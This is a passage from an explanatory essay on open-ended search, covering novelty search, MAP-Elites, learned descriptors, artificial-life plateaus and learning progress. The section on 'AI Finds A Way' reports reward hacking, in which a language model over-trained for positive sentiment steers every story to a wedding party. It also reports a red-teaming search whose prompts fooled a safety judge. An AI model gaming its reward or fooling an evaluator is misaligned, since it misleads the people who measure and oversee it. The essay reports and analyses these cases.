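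People also choose the behaviour descriptor, and this choice matters. Lehman and Stanley tested several descriptors on the hard maze. A descriptor of 400 numbers, which recorded each robot's position 200 times, caused no significant loss of performance. Dividing the maze into a grid and treating robots that stopped in the same square as identical usually did little harm either, but the worst grid, with only 16 squares, made the search about three times slower.

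When each robot was described only by its distance from the goal, novelty search solved the maze in just 11 of 40 runs. All robots on a circle around the goal looked the same, so a robot on the right path could seem familiar because another had reached a dead end at the same distance. A descriptor can be long or crude and still work, but it has to distinguish the stepping stones from the dead ends. In the maze, people already knew to record position.

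There may also be too many easy ways to be different. Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls from the hard maze, which let robots wander off into empty space. A robot could then count as novel by stopping somewhere new outside, without learning anything about the maze. Novelty search succeeded in only 5 of 100 runs. Lehman and Stanley answer that rewarding closeness to the goal did no better, succeeding in 2 of 100. They add that the search can be narrowed by giving credit only to behaviours that meet a minimal criterion. This is a sensible remedy, but people have to choose that criterion too. They also concede that novelty search can keep producing robots long after it has solved a maze, each stopping in a slightly different spot, and that human observers would find this "underwhelming".

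Many other methods keep the original goal and try to avoid its dead ends. Some protect unusual candidates from competition, some occasionally accept a worse score, and some add a bonus for exploring. AlphaGo was trained with a fixed reward for winning, against opponents drawn from a population of its earlier versions. Lehman and Stanley reply that NEAT already protects unusual designs, yet it still got stuck in the hard maze when candidates were selected for closeness to the goal. They add that if a score carries too little information, perhaps no method that relies solely on it can succeed. They also cite a mathematical result that no search method can overcome deception on every problem. But that result also applies to novelty search, and their other replies don't rule out combining a goal with something else.

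Lehman and Stanley report one such combination from a 2009 study by Jean-Baptiste Mouret, who repeated the maze experiment with a different algorithm. Searching for novelty alone found solutions fastest, but combining novelty with the original objective found more exact ones. Lehman and Stanley also propose using novelty search to find a rough solution and then an objective to refine it. *Emergence of Novelty in Evolutionary Algorithms* (2022) goes further by leaving out any explicit measure of novelty. It describes an environment and objective function redesigned so that varied behaviour would arise as a by-product, and reports results competitive with novelty search on the same mazes.

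### The argument in 2026

The argument has since spread from evolved robots to AI in general. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which Lehman co-wrote, collects 26 stories of AI systems that surprised their makers. Several involve *reward hacking*, where a system gets a high score without doing what its designers intended. At OpenAI, for example, a team trained a language model too hard to score well on positive sentiment, and it began steering every story towards a wedding party. Dharna and colleagues doubt that better scores alone can solve this, since a system may find ways to exploit those too. Citing Stanley and Lehman, they add that sticking strictly to even a carefully specified objective may prevent the exploration that leads to discoveries. They want systems that can go beyond what people expect while still doing what people intend.

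The hard maze and the wedding-party model show two problems that need different remedies. In the maze, a robot would get the highest score by reaching the goal, which is what the researchers wanted, but the search failed to find a robot that could. The wedding-party model reached a high score, but the score was a poor measure of what people wanted. Exploration may help with the maze, but it doesn't correct a bad score and may even find more ways to exploit one.

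Rainbow Teaming, another system that Dharna and colleagues describe, illustrates this. It used quality-diversity search to build an archive of varied prompts that would make a language model respond unsafely, and a second model judged the responses. The search found prompts that led the judge to label safe responses as unsafe, and these filled the archive. The researchers kept the diverse search and replaced the judge with one that compared responses, which was harder to fool.

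In other stories in the collection, systems with fixed standards made discoveries. The physicist Mario Krenn wrote a program that assembled virtual optics experiments and looked for a particular kind of quantum entanglement, a link between the states of separate particles. Whenever a set-up produced a useful result, the program added it to its toolbox as a stepping stone for later experiments, but the standard for a useful result stayed the same. The program found a ten-dimensional entangled state with equipment that Krenn had thought could produce at most nine dimensions.

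FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system, used a language model to rewrite programs and a fixed evaluator to check the results. It led to the largest improvement in 20 years in a lower bound for the cap set problem, which asks how many points one can choose from a grid without any three falling on a line. Alex Novikov, one of its researchers, attributes its creativity to "hill climbing in the code space", the kind of search that misleading objectives are supposed to defeat. But people helped by noticing a symmetry in the early results and restricting the search to solutions that had it. The search may also have succeeded partly because a language model can use its training data to change a whole idea at once, and so depends less on small steps that each improve the score.

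A direct test would compare two versions of the same language-model search, one that rewards progress towards a goal and one that rewards diversity. Zhang and colleagues' experiment comes fairly close, since their self-improving programs did better with open-ended exploration than without it under the same fixed evaluator. Earle and colleagues instead recreated Picbreeder with AI models in place of its human users. In the main version, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro looked at 15 pictures at a time and chose which to breed. After 20 generations it published one picture, which others could then breed from. Each experiment lasted 2,000 sessions, and the researchers repeated it six times. They gave the model no target and had no comparison group with one, so their results can't show whether a target would have done harm.

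Removing the target isn't enough to make a model's pictures as varied as people's. The model's pictures looked more like recognisable objects than randomly selected ones did, but they were hardly more varied. On a measure of how widely the pictures spread, the model scored 0.614, random selection 0.612 and the human archive 0.681. The model kept choosing similar pictures, and some archives contained dozens of near-identical foxes or fishbones. Drawing on 1,000 invented personalities raised the score to 0.665, but 10–20% of the pictures were then unreadable noise-like patterns. Neither the people nor the models had an overall target, so the difference must come largely from how they chose. People also made bigger leaps between published pictures, in one case from a face to an eye, then to a frog and then to a car.

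## If novelty is measured against past finds, does the objective stay fixed?

Novelty search used the same formula throughout the maze experiments, but the robots it favoured changed from one generation to the next because the formula compared them with past finds. Similarly, a shopper who always buys whatever the cupboard lacks may buy rice one week and lentils the next.

### One rule, changing favourites

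A novelty score depends on a candidate x and an archive A of past finds, so it can be written as F(x, A). At time t, when the archive is A_t, the search rewards F(x, A_t). This is the *effective objective*, what a fixed rule rewards given the current history. It can change as the archive changes, even though F stays the same.

Suppose the candidates are points on a line, and F is the distance to the nearest archived point. The archive holds 0, 1 and 10. Candidate 5 is 4 away from its nearest neighbour, and candidate 7 is 3 away from its own, so the search prefers 5 and archives it:

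| Archive | Score of 5 | Score of 7 | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 10 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| 0, 1, 5, 10 | 0 | 2 | 7 |

The ranking has flipped, though nobody changed the rule. A growing archive can lower a candidate's score but never raise it, because a new entry can reduce the distance to the candidate's nearest neighbour but can't increase it.

If the line runs only from 0 to 10, the best available score also falls as the archive grows. Once 5 is in the archive, the best score is 2.5, at point 7.5. Archiving 7.5 lowers the best score to 2, at point 3, and archiving 3 lowers it to 1.25. *BR-NS* (2021) reports a similar pattern in a bounded behaviour space, where two versions of novelty search eventually covered the whole space and the population's novelty fell over time. On an endless line, the best score need not fall, because there is always a point further out.

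Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) use the same formula in *Novelty Search with Cross-Task Collaborative Discovery*, but say that novelty search has a dynamic objective, unlike ordinary optimisation, which has a fixed one. The effective objective does change with the archive, but the archive is an input to their formula, and the formula itself never changes.

They also give a formula that mixes novelty with an ordinary quality score f(x):

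w × f(x) + (1 − w) × F(x, A)

The weight w limits how far the archive can move the objective. Suppose candidate 5 has a quality of 6 and candidate 7 has a quality of 5. With w = 0.5, candidate 5 leads 5 to 4 at first, but trails 3 to 3.5 once it is in the archive. With w = 0.8, candidate 5 leads both before and after it is archived. People who want variety without losing control of quality can therefore use w to choose how much of the score may change.

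### How MAP-Elites raises the bar

Quality-diversity search can also keep quality and novelty apart. Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, introduced the best-known method, MAP-Elites. One of their examples is a search for the fastest robot of every height and weight, which works like this:

1. People choose the quality measure, speed, and the features, height and weight. They divide the range of each feature into intervals, which makes a grid of cells.
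2. The program generates random robots, measures them and puts each in the cell for its height and weight. If several belong in one cell, it keeps only the fastest, which is that cell's *elite*.
3. It picks an occupied cell at random, makes an altered copy of the elite and measures the copy.
4. The copy gets the cell for its own height and weight if that cell is empty or if it is faster than the elite there. Otherwise the program discards it.

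The program then repeats the last two steps. Here is an invented run with only four cells:

| New robot | Speed (m/s) | Speed to beat | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, light | 2.0 | None | Kept |
| Tall, heavy | 0.5 | None | Kept |
| Short, light | 1.5 | 2.0 | Discarded |
| Tall, light | 1.0 | None | Kept |
| Tall, heavy | 0.8 | 0.5 | Replaces the elite |
| Short, heavy | 0.6 | None | Kept, and the grid is full |
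| Tall, heavy | 0.7 | 0.8 | Discarded |

The third robot is three times as fast as the second, but it competes only with other short, light robots, so the program discards it. The program would have kept the last robot if it had arrived two robots earlier. Speed means the same thing in every row, and only the speed a robot has to beat has changed.

Mouret and Clune write that the search expands into new niches "until there are none left", though some cells may stay empty because physics allows no such robot. Once every cell that can be filled is full, a robot can enter only by being faster than the elite in its cell. The speed needed to enter never falls, so if each combination of height and weight has a top speed, the remaining improvements must shrink towards zero. A robot that moves in an entirely new way is kept only if it is also the fastest found so far for its height and weight.

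In preliminary experiments, Mouret and Clune also used MAP-Elites to design small neural networks for recognising patterns. Over 20 runs, it found a better single network than an algorithm that selected only for performance. They traced the ancestry of four elites and found that the lineages often passed through distant parts of the grid. A search with a fixed quality measure can therefore keep stepping stones to better designs if unlike designs don't have to compete.

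### Learning what counts as different

In all these examples, people chose the behaviour descriptor and kept it fixed. Some newer methods learn it during the run. *Unsupervised Behaviour Discovery with Quality-Diversity Optimisation* (Grillotti and Cully, 2021) presents one called AURORA. In one of the paper's tasks, a simulated six-legged robot moves for three seconds, and then a camera photographs it from above. A neural network called an autoencoder learns to compress each photograph from 12,288 numbers to a few, ten by default, from which it can roughly rebuild the original. Those few numbers are the robot's descriptor.

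The program retrains the autoencoder on the contents of the archive at widening intervals, after 10, 30, 60, 100 and 150 iterations, and so on. Each time, it recalculates the descriptor of every robot in the archive. It also adjusts how different a robot must be to get in, to keep the archive near a target size of 5,000 for this task. If it raises the required difference, it removes some robots from the archive.

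Grillotti and Cully compared AURORA with a similar search whose hand-written descriptor recorded only where the robot stopped. With a descriptor of more than two numbers, AURORA found a wider range of final postures, and in some runs the robot learned to roll onto its back. In another task, where a robot arm pushed a puck, AURORA found more varied routes to the same end point, though the hand-written descriptor gave better average quality. AURORA had richer data in both tasks, so the comparison shows that a learned descriptor can capture differences people left out, but it doesn't show that relearning the descriptor during the run caused the improvement.

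Learning a descriptor comes closer to goal revision than a growing archive does. Suppose the archive contains one robot, which stopped upright at position 3, and a new robot stops at position 3 on its back. If the descriptor records only position, the new robot's novelty is 0. If retraining then adds a number for posture, 0 for upright and 4 for on its back, the new robot's novelty rises to 4, though neither the robot nor the archive has changed. Adding more robots to the archive could never have raised that novelty.

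Engineers can test for a change in the scoring rule by scoring the same candidates against the same archive entries before and after an update. If the ranking changes, the rule has changed. This is similar to the check for altered evaluators in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*. On the ladder of levels, retraining in AURORA changes part of the reward function, while the retraining procedure stays fixed.

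Relearning the descriptor may not produce more variety. Jónsson, Erdem and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Definitions of Quality and Diversity in Sonic Measurement Spaces*, used MAP-Elites to search for synthetic sounds on a grid of 10,000 cells. Some descriptors came from principal component analysis (PCA), a standard way to summarise many measurements with a few. They ran each version five times, with 300,000 evaluations per run:

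| Descriptor | Final diversity | Share of cells filled | "Goal switches" per cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA, trained once | 0.512 | 75% | 7.3 |
| PCA, retrained during the run | 0.514 | 44% | 34.8 |
| Two features chosen by hand | 0.148 | 89% | 7.8 |

A "goal switch" happens when a cell's new elite descends from the elite of another cell, so it is a change of task, not a revision of goals. Jónsson and colleagues take the extra switches under retraining as a sign that it prevents stagnation. But they acknowledge that retraining causes some of these switches directly, since sounds from separate cells can land in the same cell afterwards and have to compete. They measured diversity the same way throughout, and it ended up no higher with retraining.

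In these experiments, changing the quality measure before the run increased diversity much more than repeatedly relearning the descriptor did. Most of the searches scored each sound by its similarity to one reference sound. Comparing each sound with the 15 most similar entries in a large collection instead raised diversity from 0.514 to 0.801. People chose this measure once and kept it.

The harm done by retraining also depends on how a system handles its archive. *SpecEvo* (2026), which evolves programs with language models, refits its descriptors after every 50 evaluations but moves each niche to wherever its current occupant now falls, so no program loses its place merely because the descriptors changed. An automatic descriptor can also rest on a fixed idea of difference. In *AutoQD*, Hedayatian and Nikolaidis (2025) derive descriptors from how often a policy visits each situation and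 takes each action there, and prove that their estimates approach an exact mathematical distance as the data grows.

### Letting a language model decide

Language models can judge novelty without a list of features. *QD-Rec* (Ishida, Makino and Sugiura, 2026) describes a system that recommends things such as books or companies to buy, each with a written reason. The system finds the three most similar recommendations in its archive and asks a language model whether the new one is novel. If it is, the system keeps it. Otherwise, the model compares it with the most similar archived one, without knowing which is new, and the system keeps the better of the two. The model and its instructions stay the same, but people cannot look up what the model will count as novel.

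A language model can also supply the dimensions. *Autonomously Acquiring Robot Manipulation Skills with Language-Driven Quality-Diversity* (2026) uses one to propose behaviour descriptors for a robot's task, which the search tries in sequence. The model also writes the success condition and three possible quality measures, so it helps define both quality and difference. *Foundation Model Self-Play* (2025) finds each candidate's nearest neighbour using a fixed embedding, which is a numerical summary of the candidate. The paper suggests that engineers could retrain the embedding during a run so that the system learns new dimensions.

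The clearest example of a model adding dimensions to a working standard comes from a tool for evaluating chatbots. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, wanted to score how well chatbots give emotional support. They started with seven dimensions, including whether a chatbot knows when not to give advice. In each round a language model proposed three changes, which could add a dimension, drop one or add a test conversation. The tool adopted the best proposal only if it raised this product:

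separation of models × stability across runs × performance on unseen conversations × lack of overlap between dimensions

Each factor lies between 0 and 1. Multiplying three factors of 0.9 by one of 0.1 gives only about 0.07, so a proposal can't easily win by sacrificing one factor to the others. The tool grew to eleven dimensions over eleven rounds, with seven changes adopted and four rolled back. It rejected a proposal to drop the dimension about advice, and a dimension about uncertainty that the model nominated five times. The scoring rule changed repeatedly under a fixed selection rule.

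### Can any changing goal be called fixed?

A defender of fixed goals could say that none of these systems has changed its goal. AURORA's descriptor depends on its past finds and its training, which are both part of the run's history, h. A single function G(x, h) would therefore give the right score every time.

But this reasoning would make any series of changing goals count as one fixed goal. Suppose the cook in the restaurant judges soups by how many bowls are emptied in spring, by how few ingredients they need in summer, and by colour in autumn. If G uses the date to pick that season's standard, then G never changes, and by this reasoning the cook has had one goal all along.

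A fixed goal can also be made to look changeable. *Dominated Novelty Search* (Bahlous-Boldi, Janmohamed and colleagues, 2025) shows that quality-diversity methods don't need a separate grid or archive, because an ordinary genetic algorithm can do the same job if it adjusts every candidate's score in each generation. To reproduce MAP-Elites, it keeps the best score in each cell and lowers the others to minus infinity. Candidates therefore compete in the same way whether MAP-Elites is described as a fixed quality measure with a grid that fills up or as scores that change every generation.

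If every possible history fits some fixed objective, saying that a system has one tells us nothing. To distinguish between systems, we need facts that stay the same however we describe them, such as whether people set the rule for change in advance. F(x, A) could have been written down before the search began, whereas the cook's G couldn't have been written until autumn, and even then it wouldn't give the standard for winter.

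By itself, this test is too easy to pass, because people can also write "adopt whatever standard the language model suggests" as a rule in advance. So it matters who can edit the standard. A program running MAP-Elites can change the speed to beat only by producing faster robots. The language model in Huang and colleagues' tool can propose dimensions, but it can't adopt them or change the product used to decide.

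Control of the archive matters as much as control of the formula. If the search on the line could leave candidate 5 out of its archive, it could score 4 for the same find repeatedly. F would be unchanged, but the search would no longer reward novelty.

The remaining test is whether people could have predicted what the system would come to favour. Mouret and Clune say this is easier for MAP-Elites, where only the number of filled cells and the quality of the elites change. Under novelty search, an empty region can become crowded and later look sparse again, so people can't easily predict where the search will concentrate. Still, if they chose to record a robot's position, they know the search will favour new positions. They know less with AURORA, because its autoencoder may pick up any difference in the sensor data.

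| System | Did people set the rule for change in advance? | Who or what can change the standard during a run? | Could people predict what it would favour? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty search | Yes | Nothing in the program | The kind of difference, but not the order |
| MAP-Elites | Yes | Nothing in the program | Yes, better designs in every cell |
| AURORA | Yes, a training method and schedule | Retraining changes the descriptor | Only that the difference would show in the sensor data |
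| Huang and colleagues' tool | Yes, a test for every proposal | A language model proposes and a fixed test decides | Some properties of new dimensions, but not their content |
| The cook (invented) | No | The cook | No |

The answer is similar for AURORA and the chatbot tool, but a mistake would matter more in the tool. If AURORA learns a useless descriptor, it fills its archive with robots that differ in trivial ways, but its designers' measure of a good robot does not change. A bad dimension in the tool could change which chatbot scores higher. Huang and colleagues made each adopted change reversible on its own, so a mistake can be undone, but only if someone notices it.

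## Why did artificial-life experiments stop producing novelty?

Novelty search follows a scoring rule that people wrote, but many artificial-life systems have no scoring rule. Their designers build a simulated world, add something that can copy itself and leave the rest to natural selection. Most of these systems still stopped inventing, which suggests that a designer's fixed target is not the only obstacle to invention. Taylor (2015), in *Requirements for Open-Ended Evolution in Natural and Artificial Systems*, reports that they tend to settle rather quickly into a state beyond which nothing qualitatively new appears. This is a *plateau*, the point after which a system stops producing the kind of novelty researchers are measuring.

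### Tierra and Avida

In Tierra, which Tom Ray described in 1991, the organisms are short computer programs written in a language of 32 instructions. Each program copies itself into free memory, sometimes with errors, and the programs compete for memory and processor time. Ray gave them no task. Soon there evolved parasites, which were shorter programs that used their neighbours' copying code. Next came hyperparasites, which took processor time from other programs to copy themselves, and then social hyperparasites, which could copy themselves this way only by cooperating. Each new type changed what a program needed to survive, even though the rules of the system stayed the same.

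In *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution*, Standish writes that Tierra and its successor Avida produce a rich variety of organisms at first but "ultimately peter out". He measured the complexity of the programs in a Tierra run of six billion instructions. His measure roughly counts the instructions that affect how a program interacts with others, so padding does not increase it. He tested the programs against each other in pairs and grouped those that behaved identically, which left only 26 types. The programs grew from 80 instructions to as many as 526, but their complexity did not rise. The original 80-instruction program had a complexity of about 70, and a 397-instruction type that appeared after 3.3 billion steps had a complexity of about 34. Standish adds that the run was not especially long and that complexity may need more time to build up.

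Avida's programs live on a grid, and each new copy overwrites whatever occupied its cell. Researchers can reward programs with extra processor time for solving logic problems. In *The MODES Toolbox* (2019), Dolson, Vostinar and colleagues ran Avida 30 times with these rewards and 30 times without them. They measured novelty by counting program types that had never appeared before and whose descendants lasted. Novelty declined gradually, presumably because useful mutations became harder to find.

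Complexity behaved differently. When programs had no problems to solve, it rose quickly, then fell as they shed code that slowed their copying. With the logic problems, it was still rising when the runs ended. A system can therefore plateau on one measure but not on another.

### Counting what lasts

The most widely used test comes from Bedau, Snyder and Packard (1998), in *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics*. The researcher first chooses the *components* to count, such as genotypes in a simulation or families of species in the fossil record. Each component has a counter that goes up by one for every time step it exists, on the reasoning that useful innovations last. Three statistics follow:

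- *Diversity* is the number of components present.
- *Mean activity* is the sum of their counters divided by the diversity.
- *New activity* is the sum of the counters that have only just reached a level suggesting usefulness, divided by the diversity.

To find that level, Bedau and colleagues compare the simulation with a *neutral shadow*. The shadow has the same mutation rate and the same timing of births and deaths as the real run, but the creatures that reproduce or die are picked at random, so components last only by luck. They look for the age beyond which a component is more likely to come from the real run than from the shadow, and count components in a narrow window around that age as new.

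Suppose a simulation contains three genotypes with ages of 60, 30 and 10, and the window for new activity runs from 25 to 35. Diversity is 3, mean activity is 100 / 3, or about 33, and new activity is 30 / 3 = 10. If the middle genotype dies out and no other genotype enters the window, new activity falls to zero, however long the oldest genotype survives.

Bedau and colleagues subtract the shadow's activity, then sort systems into three classes. A system is "unbounded" if its highest value so far keeps growing at least in proportion to time.

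| Class of activity | Diversity | New activity | Mean activity | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Absent | Bounded | Zero | Zero | Any neutral shadow |
| 2. Bounded | Bounded | Positive | Bounded | Echo, with moderate mutation and frequent interaction |
| 3. Unbounded | Unbounded | Positive | Bounded | The fossil record |

Echo is John Holland's simulation of agents that fight, trade and mate. Bedau and colleagues varied its mutation rate, how often agents interacted and how much energy they needed to stay alive, but Echo always stayed within the first two classes. The fossil record fell into the third class in two data sets, one covering 7,111 families of all kinds and the other 3,358 families of marine animals. Bedau and colleagues warn that recent fossils are more plentiful than old ones, which may exaggerate the growth in diversity.

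They also acknowledge that the statistics can't directly record a new *kind* of component, because the researcher has to choose the components first. But they expect a major innovation to show up at other levels. For example, the origin of multicellular life would show up in a count of cell types. *Adaptive Exploration in Lenia with Intrinsic Multi-Objective Ranking* (2025) argues instead that truly open-ended behaviour will move outside any measure people define in advance.

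### What a pass is worth

Maley (1999), in *Four Steps Toward Open-Ended Evolution*, tried to pass the test with four models that were as simple as possible. The third is a grid of 256 by 256 squares, each holding a "host", a fixed string of 32 ones and zeros. "Parasites", also 32-digit strings, spread across the grid, mutate, and displace neighbours if they match the host at least as well. The model stops when half the squares are full. In the fourth model the hosts evolve too, and do better the less they match their parasites.

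Maley reports unbounded activity in both models, but adds that nobody would be satisfied with the third model as an example of open-ended evolution. Its niches come from outside the population, and its products would never surprise anyone.

Whether these models passed is disputed. The third had less new activity than its own shadow, and Maley relied on the two curves crossing later. The fourth had lower mean activity than its shadow. Channon's *Unbounded Evolutionary Dynamics in a System of Agents* (2006) rejects the claim that either model passed, for these reasons and because Maley examined the models only while they were still filling empty space. Maley argues in defence that life on Earth may still be filling empty space too, since most of the sunlight that reaches the planet goes unused. If so, the fossil record shows a long period of growth that might still end.

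The test measures whether different things keep arriving and lasting, but not how they differ, so passing it is weak evidence of invention in the ordinary sense. *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution* (Packard, Bedau and colleagues, 2019) describes a simple system by Arend Hintze that endlessly produces new but statistically very similar entities.

The test can also miss useful mutations. Maley points out that in a fast arms race, such a mutation may spread and become obsolete before its counter has risen far.

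Channon's own system, Geb, is a stronger candidate. Up to 400 agents live on a 20-by-20 grid. Each agent's genes contain rules for growing a neural network, which controls when it turns, moves, mates or kills the agent in front of it. Geb has no score, so an agent's success depends entirely on what it and its neighbours do. The first dominant species turned in tight circles while trying to mate and kill at the same time. Then "rebels" evolved, which could turn to face these agents and hold their direction. Later behaviour was too complicated for Channon to interpret.

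Channon used parts of the growth rules as components. In a typical run of six million time steps, with more than 580 million births, new activity stayed positive and mean activity kept growing. The small population bounded diversity, so this was a variant of class 3 in which mean activity grows because components last longer.

Channon passed the test, then found two faults in it. The shadow evolves separately from the real run, so the comparison becomes less meaningful the longer both continue. The mean is also easy to distort. Suppose nine components are always about 10 steps old and a tenth never dies. After 1,000 steps the mean is 109, and after 10,000 it is 1,009, though nothing has improved and the median is still 10.

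Channon therefore reset the shadow to match the real run every 1,000 steps and required the median to grow as well. Geb still passed in a typical run, though five of 20 runs ended in near-extinction or stagnation, which Channon attributes largely to the small population. Channon's *A procedure for testing for Tokyo Type 1 Open-Ended Evolution* (2024) describes Geb as the only self-contained artificial system to have passed this stricter version. It also describes how Stout and Spector tried and failed to fool the test with random drift, fixed targets and targets that changed at regular intervals.

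Two doubts about Geb remain. Dolson and colleagues note that the median can grow forever if just over half the components survive unchanged, whatever happens to the rest. Packard and colleagues report that the complexity of Geb's most complex individual grows only logarithmically as the world and the networks get larger. Each doubling in size adds about the same amount, so ten such gains would require a system 1,024 times as large.

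In March 2026 a newer system, the Tree of Life Simulation, failed the stricter test in *A speciation simulation that partly passes open-endedness tests* (de Pinho and Sinapayen, 2026). Its agents move around a grid, clone themselves and eat one another. Each agent inherits sensors for detecting prey and a list of numbers, including its speed, maximum energy and lifespan. De Pinho and Sinapayen treated each value, such as a speed of 3, as a component.

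De Pinho and Sinapayen ran the simulation 20 times, for two million steps each. Judged by total activity alone, eight runs would have looked open-ended, because their activity seemed to grow without bound. Total activity levelled off in four runs and was unclear in the other eight. After they subtracted the shadow's activity, total and median activity were bounded in all 20 runs, and new activity stayed at or near zero. They classified the curves by eye, and suggest that counting individuals or species instead of genes might give a different result.

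### Three kinds of novelty

A faster agent in the Tree of Life Simulation is new only in having a new value for a property that the programmers had already listed. In 2016 Wolfgang Banzhaf and colleagues proposed a way to separate this from deeper novelty, by asking how much of an observer's description of the system has to change. The description has two layers, a *model* of the particular system and a *meta-model*, the set of concepts from which the observer builds such models. Taylor (2018), in *Evolutionary Innovations and Where to Find Them*, renamed their three kinds and gave possible examples:

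| Kind of novelty | What the observer must change | In simulated creatures | In biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | Nothing | Limbs of a new length | A different number of vertebrae |
| Expansive | The model, using existing concepts | Walking on legs, where creatures had only slithered | A chemical that is new to metabolism |
| Transformational | The concepts themselves | Flight, where creatures had only moved on the ground | Vision |

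Unlike Banzhaf and colleagues, Taylor counts endless exploratory novelty as open-ended, because a fixed space of possibilities can be too large for evolution to exhaust within the lifetime of the universe. In Banzhaf and colleagues' scheme, the first major transition, such as solitary organisms forming colonies, adds a concept to the description, so later transitions no longer count as transformational. Taylor instead judges every novelty against the original description.

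The distinction matters for the argument about goals. Taylor agrees that a population facing a fixed standard will eventually settle at a peak, and he lists ways for organisms to keep the standard moving, such as competing in arms races or altering each other's surroundings. But he concludes that all of these sustain only exploratory novelty. They keep the population moving through the space of possible organisms but don't enlarge that space.

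Taylor's suggestions for the other two kinds are tentative and concern the materials from which organisms are built. One is to use components with properties in several domains, such as mechanics, chemistry and electricity. He imagines a machine of cogwheels that gains a rod, which happens to strike a metal sheet and make a regular sound. Real metal rings when struck, but a simulated sheet would stay silent unless its programmers had included sound. In biological evolution, too, a structure that evolved for one purpose often turns out to serve another.

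Taylor also suggests using parts that do something new in combination. Simple subroutines can form an algorithm that does what none of them does alone, and amino acids can form rhodopsin, a protein that responds to light. Joining batteries in a row, by contrast, only gives more voltage. Most simulations have few components with several kinds of property. Among artificial systems, Taylor finds the most impressive transformational novelties in physical devices, such as an evolved radio.

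He argues that in nature the extra possibilities were always present in physics and chemistry, and were missing only from the observer's description. A programmer has to supply them or connect the simulation to something that does.

### Weighing the explanations

When Tierra tapered off, there were apparently few new things left for its programs to do, even though most possible programs had never been tried. There are 32⁸⁰ possible programs of 80 instructions, or about 10¹²⁰, and no run could try more than a tiny fraction of them. Yet Standish found only 26 ways of behaving. A system with finitely many states must eventually repeat itself, but Tierra tapered off far too early for that to be the reason.

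In smaller systems, a better explanation is that the space of possibilities is finite. Dolson and colleagues also evolved strings of 20 ones and zeros, of which there are only about a million. Under the basic settings, meaningful novelty had almost stopped by the end. They then penalised strings for being too similar to others. This kept the population diverse and changing but did not increase novelty at the end, presumably because the population was cycling through strings it had already found. Quality-diversity search reaches a similar limit in a bounded space, for example when MAP-Elites has filled its grid.

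Standish attributes the plateaus of Tierra and Avida mainly to poor environments, which their organisms quickly exhausted. The Avida experiments support this, because adding logic problems was enough to keep complexity rising. They also complicate the case against designer-set goals, because people chose which problems to reward, and the programs became simpler without those rewards. But the list of problems was finite, and novelty still declined.

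Maley suggests a related cause. After the first parasites, most of Tierra's innovations drove earlier species extinct without opening up any unused resource, so new species replaced old ones instead of adding to diversity.

A richer environment may not help organisms that cannot use it. Ray later tried to give Tierra's programs the complexity of the Internet. According to Standish, Ray's team got multicellular programs to persist, but had not achieved growing complexity. In his 2015 paper, Taylor notes that Tierra hard-codes the machinery that turns a program's instructions into behaviour. That machinery therefore cannot evolve, which may partly explain the result. Tierra also stops programs from overwriting each other, which limits how they can interact. Removing this protection would bring back a problem from an earlier system called Core War, in which programs could destroy each other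 too easily for evolution to continue for long.

More computing power seems to help mainly when there is something left to find. In Avida, increasing the population from 500 to 2,000 raised the rate of change slightly when the environment included logic problems, and made little difference when it didn't. DeepMind's agent AdA, trained on a far larger scale, also plateaued after about a month. Throughout training, the system prioritized tasks with the most potential for learning, so the tasks changed but the rule for choosing them did not. Hughes and colleagues attribute the plateau to the range of tasks and the size of the neural network, so it doesn't show that this rule was at fault.

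Sometimes the limit is in the observer. Hughes and colleagues imagine someone reading ever more complex Wikipedia articles. Once the reader's memory is full, they start to forget earlier articles, and a longer history stops making the next one easier to predict. The articles may still be new, but the series is no longer learnable for that reader. Channon faces a similar difficulty with Geb, whose statistics indicate continuing adaptation that he can't identify by watching.

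The remaining possible explanation is fixed objectives. Tierra had no designer-set target, and its selection pressures shifted as its ecology changed, yet its novelty still tapered off, so removing the target and letting the pressures vary is not enough to sustain novelty. Someone who believes that goals must change could answer that Tierra did have a constant standard, successful copying, which no program could revise. But natural evolution has the same standard and its record shows no comparable plateau, so the standard can't explain the difference between them.

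Changing the standard from outside did not help much either. In one of Dolson and colleagues' experiments with 20-digit strings, the scoring rule switched between two versions every 500 generations. Each switch caused a burst of change that soon died away. Alternating between two goals in such a small space is a weak test of goal revision, but it shows that a system's objective can keep changing without the system continuing to produce novelty. Stout and Spector, quoted in Channon's 2006 paper, think sustained progress needs a standard that always requires something new while old innovations stay useful. They call this "a tall order" and doubt that any simple scoring function could achieve it.

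An ecology might keep producing novelty even if the requirement for reproducing stays fixed. Dolson and colleagues describe Chromaria, a simulated world that Lisa Soros studied, in which coloured circles must find a place that matches their colour before they can reproduce. They then settle there and become part of the surroundings that later circles have to match. The requirement never changes, but each new type can create new ways to meet it. Soros removed the requirement in some experiments and the new opportunities in others, and found strong evidence that Chromaria needed both to keep producing novelty.

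## Can interestingness or learnability serve as a fixed goal for endless novelty?

Machine-learning researchers have looked for a fixed requirement that would do for a learning agent in any world what Chromaria's requirement did for its circles. They reward the agent for learning something, changing its beliefs, gaining control or doing what people would find interesting, rather than for succeeding at one task. People can write any of these rules once and leave it unchanged. If one of them sustained novelty indefinitely, inventive systems would have much less need to change their goals.

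### Learning progress and compression progress

*Learning progress* is the rate at which a learner is improving. Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025), in *MAGELLAN*, define it for a goal g as

LP(g) = P(g, t + k) − P(g, t)

where P(g, t) is the agent's probability of reaching g after t episodes of training, and k is the number of further episodes it spends on g. An agent can't observe its future success, so in practice it uses its recent improvement as an estimate. If its success rate has risen from 30% to 50%, its learning progress is 0.2. A goal it always reaches scores zero, and so does one it never reaches. Trying to predict a noisy television also scores zero, because practice doesn't help.

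Learning progress is hard to measure when there are many goals. Gaven and colleagues tested their method in a text-based world with 25,000 goals, such as picking up objects, growing plants and using them to raise herbivores and then carnivores. About 80% of the goals were impossible, like growing a lion in a scene with no water, and only 0.1% involved carnivores. One copy of a small language model acted, and another learned to predict the first copy's chance of reaching any goal. The system estimated progress by comparing current predictions with older ones. Because the predictor learned which goals were alike, practice on one goal also updated the estimates for similar ones.

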